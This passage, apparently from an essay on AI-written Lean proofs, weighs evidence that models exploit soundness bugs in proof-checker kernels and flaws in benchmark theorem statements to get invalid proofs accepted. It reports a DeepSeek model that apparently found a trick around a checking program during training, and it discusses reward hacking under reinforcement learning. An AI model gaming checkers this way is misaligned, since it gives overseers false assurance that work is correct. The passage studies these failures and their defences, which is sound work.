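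Requiring several checkers to accept a proof also means that training doesn't reward a model for partial success. If the reward is 1 only when both A and B accept, a proof that fools A but not B earns the same as nonsense. However, a person directing a search can see the two verdicts separately and look for a bug in B that fits the one already found in A. Kumar's proof needed two bugs that fitted together like this.

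Defenders can also use the same models to find bugs. Selsam, Hulin and Trail of Bits all reported the bugs they had found with AI, and Lean's developers fixed some of the summer's bugs within hours.

People securing proof checkers also have an advantage that most computer-security teams lack. Fixing a server after a break-in does not undo the theft, but an invalid proof is still in its file after the developers fix the checker, so anyone can run the corrected version and see the proof fail. Rechecking doesn't repair a model that has already been trained on invalid proofs, though its developer could at least find out which ones they were.

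*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a bet on how well people would spot a cheating proof. Max has staked $256 that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still takes 48 hours or more to expose. The flaw may be in Lean or in the theorem's statement. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, has bet against him.

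Despite their bet, Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI models to exploit them. Max argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat and that the same will happen with Lean. Thomas thinks that Lean users will notice quickly because exploits are brittle. An exploit may get past the kernel and still break when somebody prints the declaration, rebuilds it from source or inspects it with another tool, as happened with Kumar's. Investigators can also work safely from the exported file.

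Thomas's argument is good for a famous theorem that experts have reason to doubt, weaker for routine lemmas, and weaker still for training, where nobody reads 8,192 proofs a round. A developer could automate his tests and run them on every candidate, but any test that affects the reward becomes one more checker for the model to get past.

Thomas worries about an exploit inside a very large proof, and such proofs now exist. According to Anthropic, its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems. The company lists comparator and nanoda as independent external checkers of the proof. Comparator always uses the official kernel, so this claim relies on the same two kernels that both accepted an invalid proof in August. There is no sign that Anthropic's proof depends on that fault or any other. Rechecking it with the corrected kernels would rule out the known faults with little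 effort, whereas reading its 13 million lines would be impractical.

### Whether training has found a flaw shared by several checkers

In December 2025 Rute warned in the Zulip Chat Archive that an AI system might exploit anything from inconsistent assumptions to a true soundness bug to make a proof look believable. He added that this had been "rare so far". The following summer, people used AI to find several soundness bugs, but nobody has publicly documented a training run that discovered a kernel flaw shared by several checkers.

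In no known case has an AI system, without being asked, found an invalid proof that exploits a mistake shared by several kernels. DeepSeek's model apparently found its trick unprompted during training, but the trick got around a single checking program and never a kernel. Kumar's proof passed two kernels, but he presented it as a stunt, and the kernels failed because of different bugs. In August Selsam's models produced an invalid proof that exploited what appears to be the same mistake in two kernels, but Lean's developers describe that work as deliberate testing.

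In the August case, a model might have found the bug by cheating during training. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported deliberately or discovered some because a model was cheating. He offers no evidence for the second possibility and asks readers who know to tell him. If a model did find the faulty proposition test while it was supposed to be proving theorems, it would be the first known case of its kind. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the task the model was given when it produced the proof.

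The evidence is stronger for flaws in theorem statements, which affect every kernel at once. The two faulty statements in PutnamBench and the contradictory assumptions in CombiBench led to proofs that any correct kernel would accept. DeepSeek's model found all three flaws while following its instructions. For now, a developer training a prover has more documented reason to worry about the statements in the training set than about a bug shared by several kernels.
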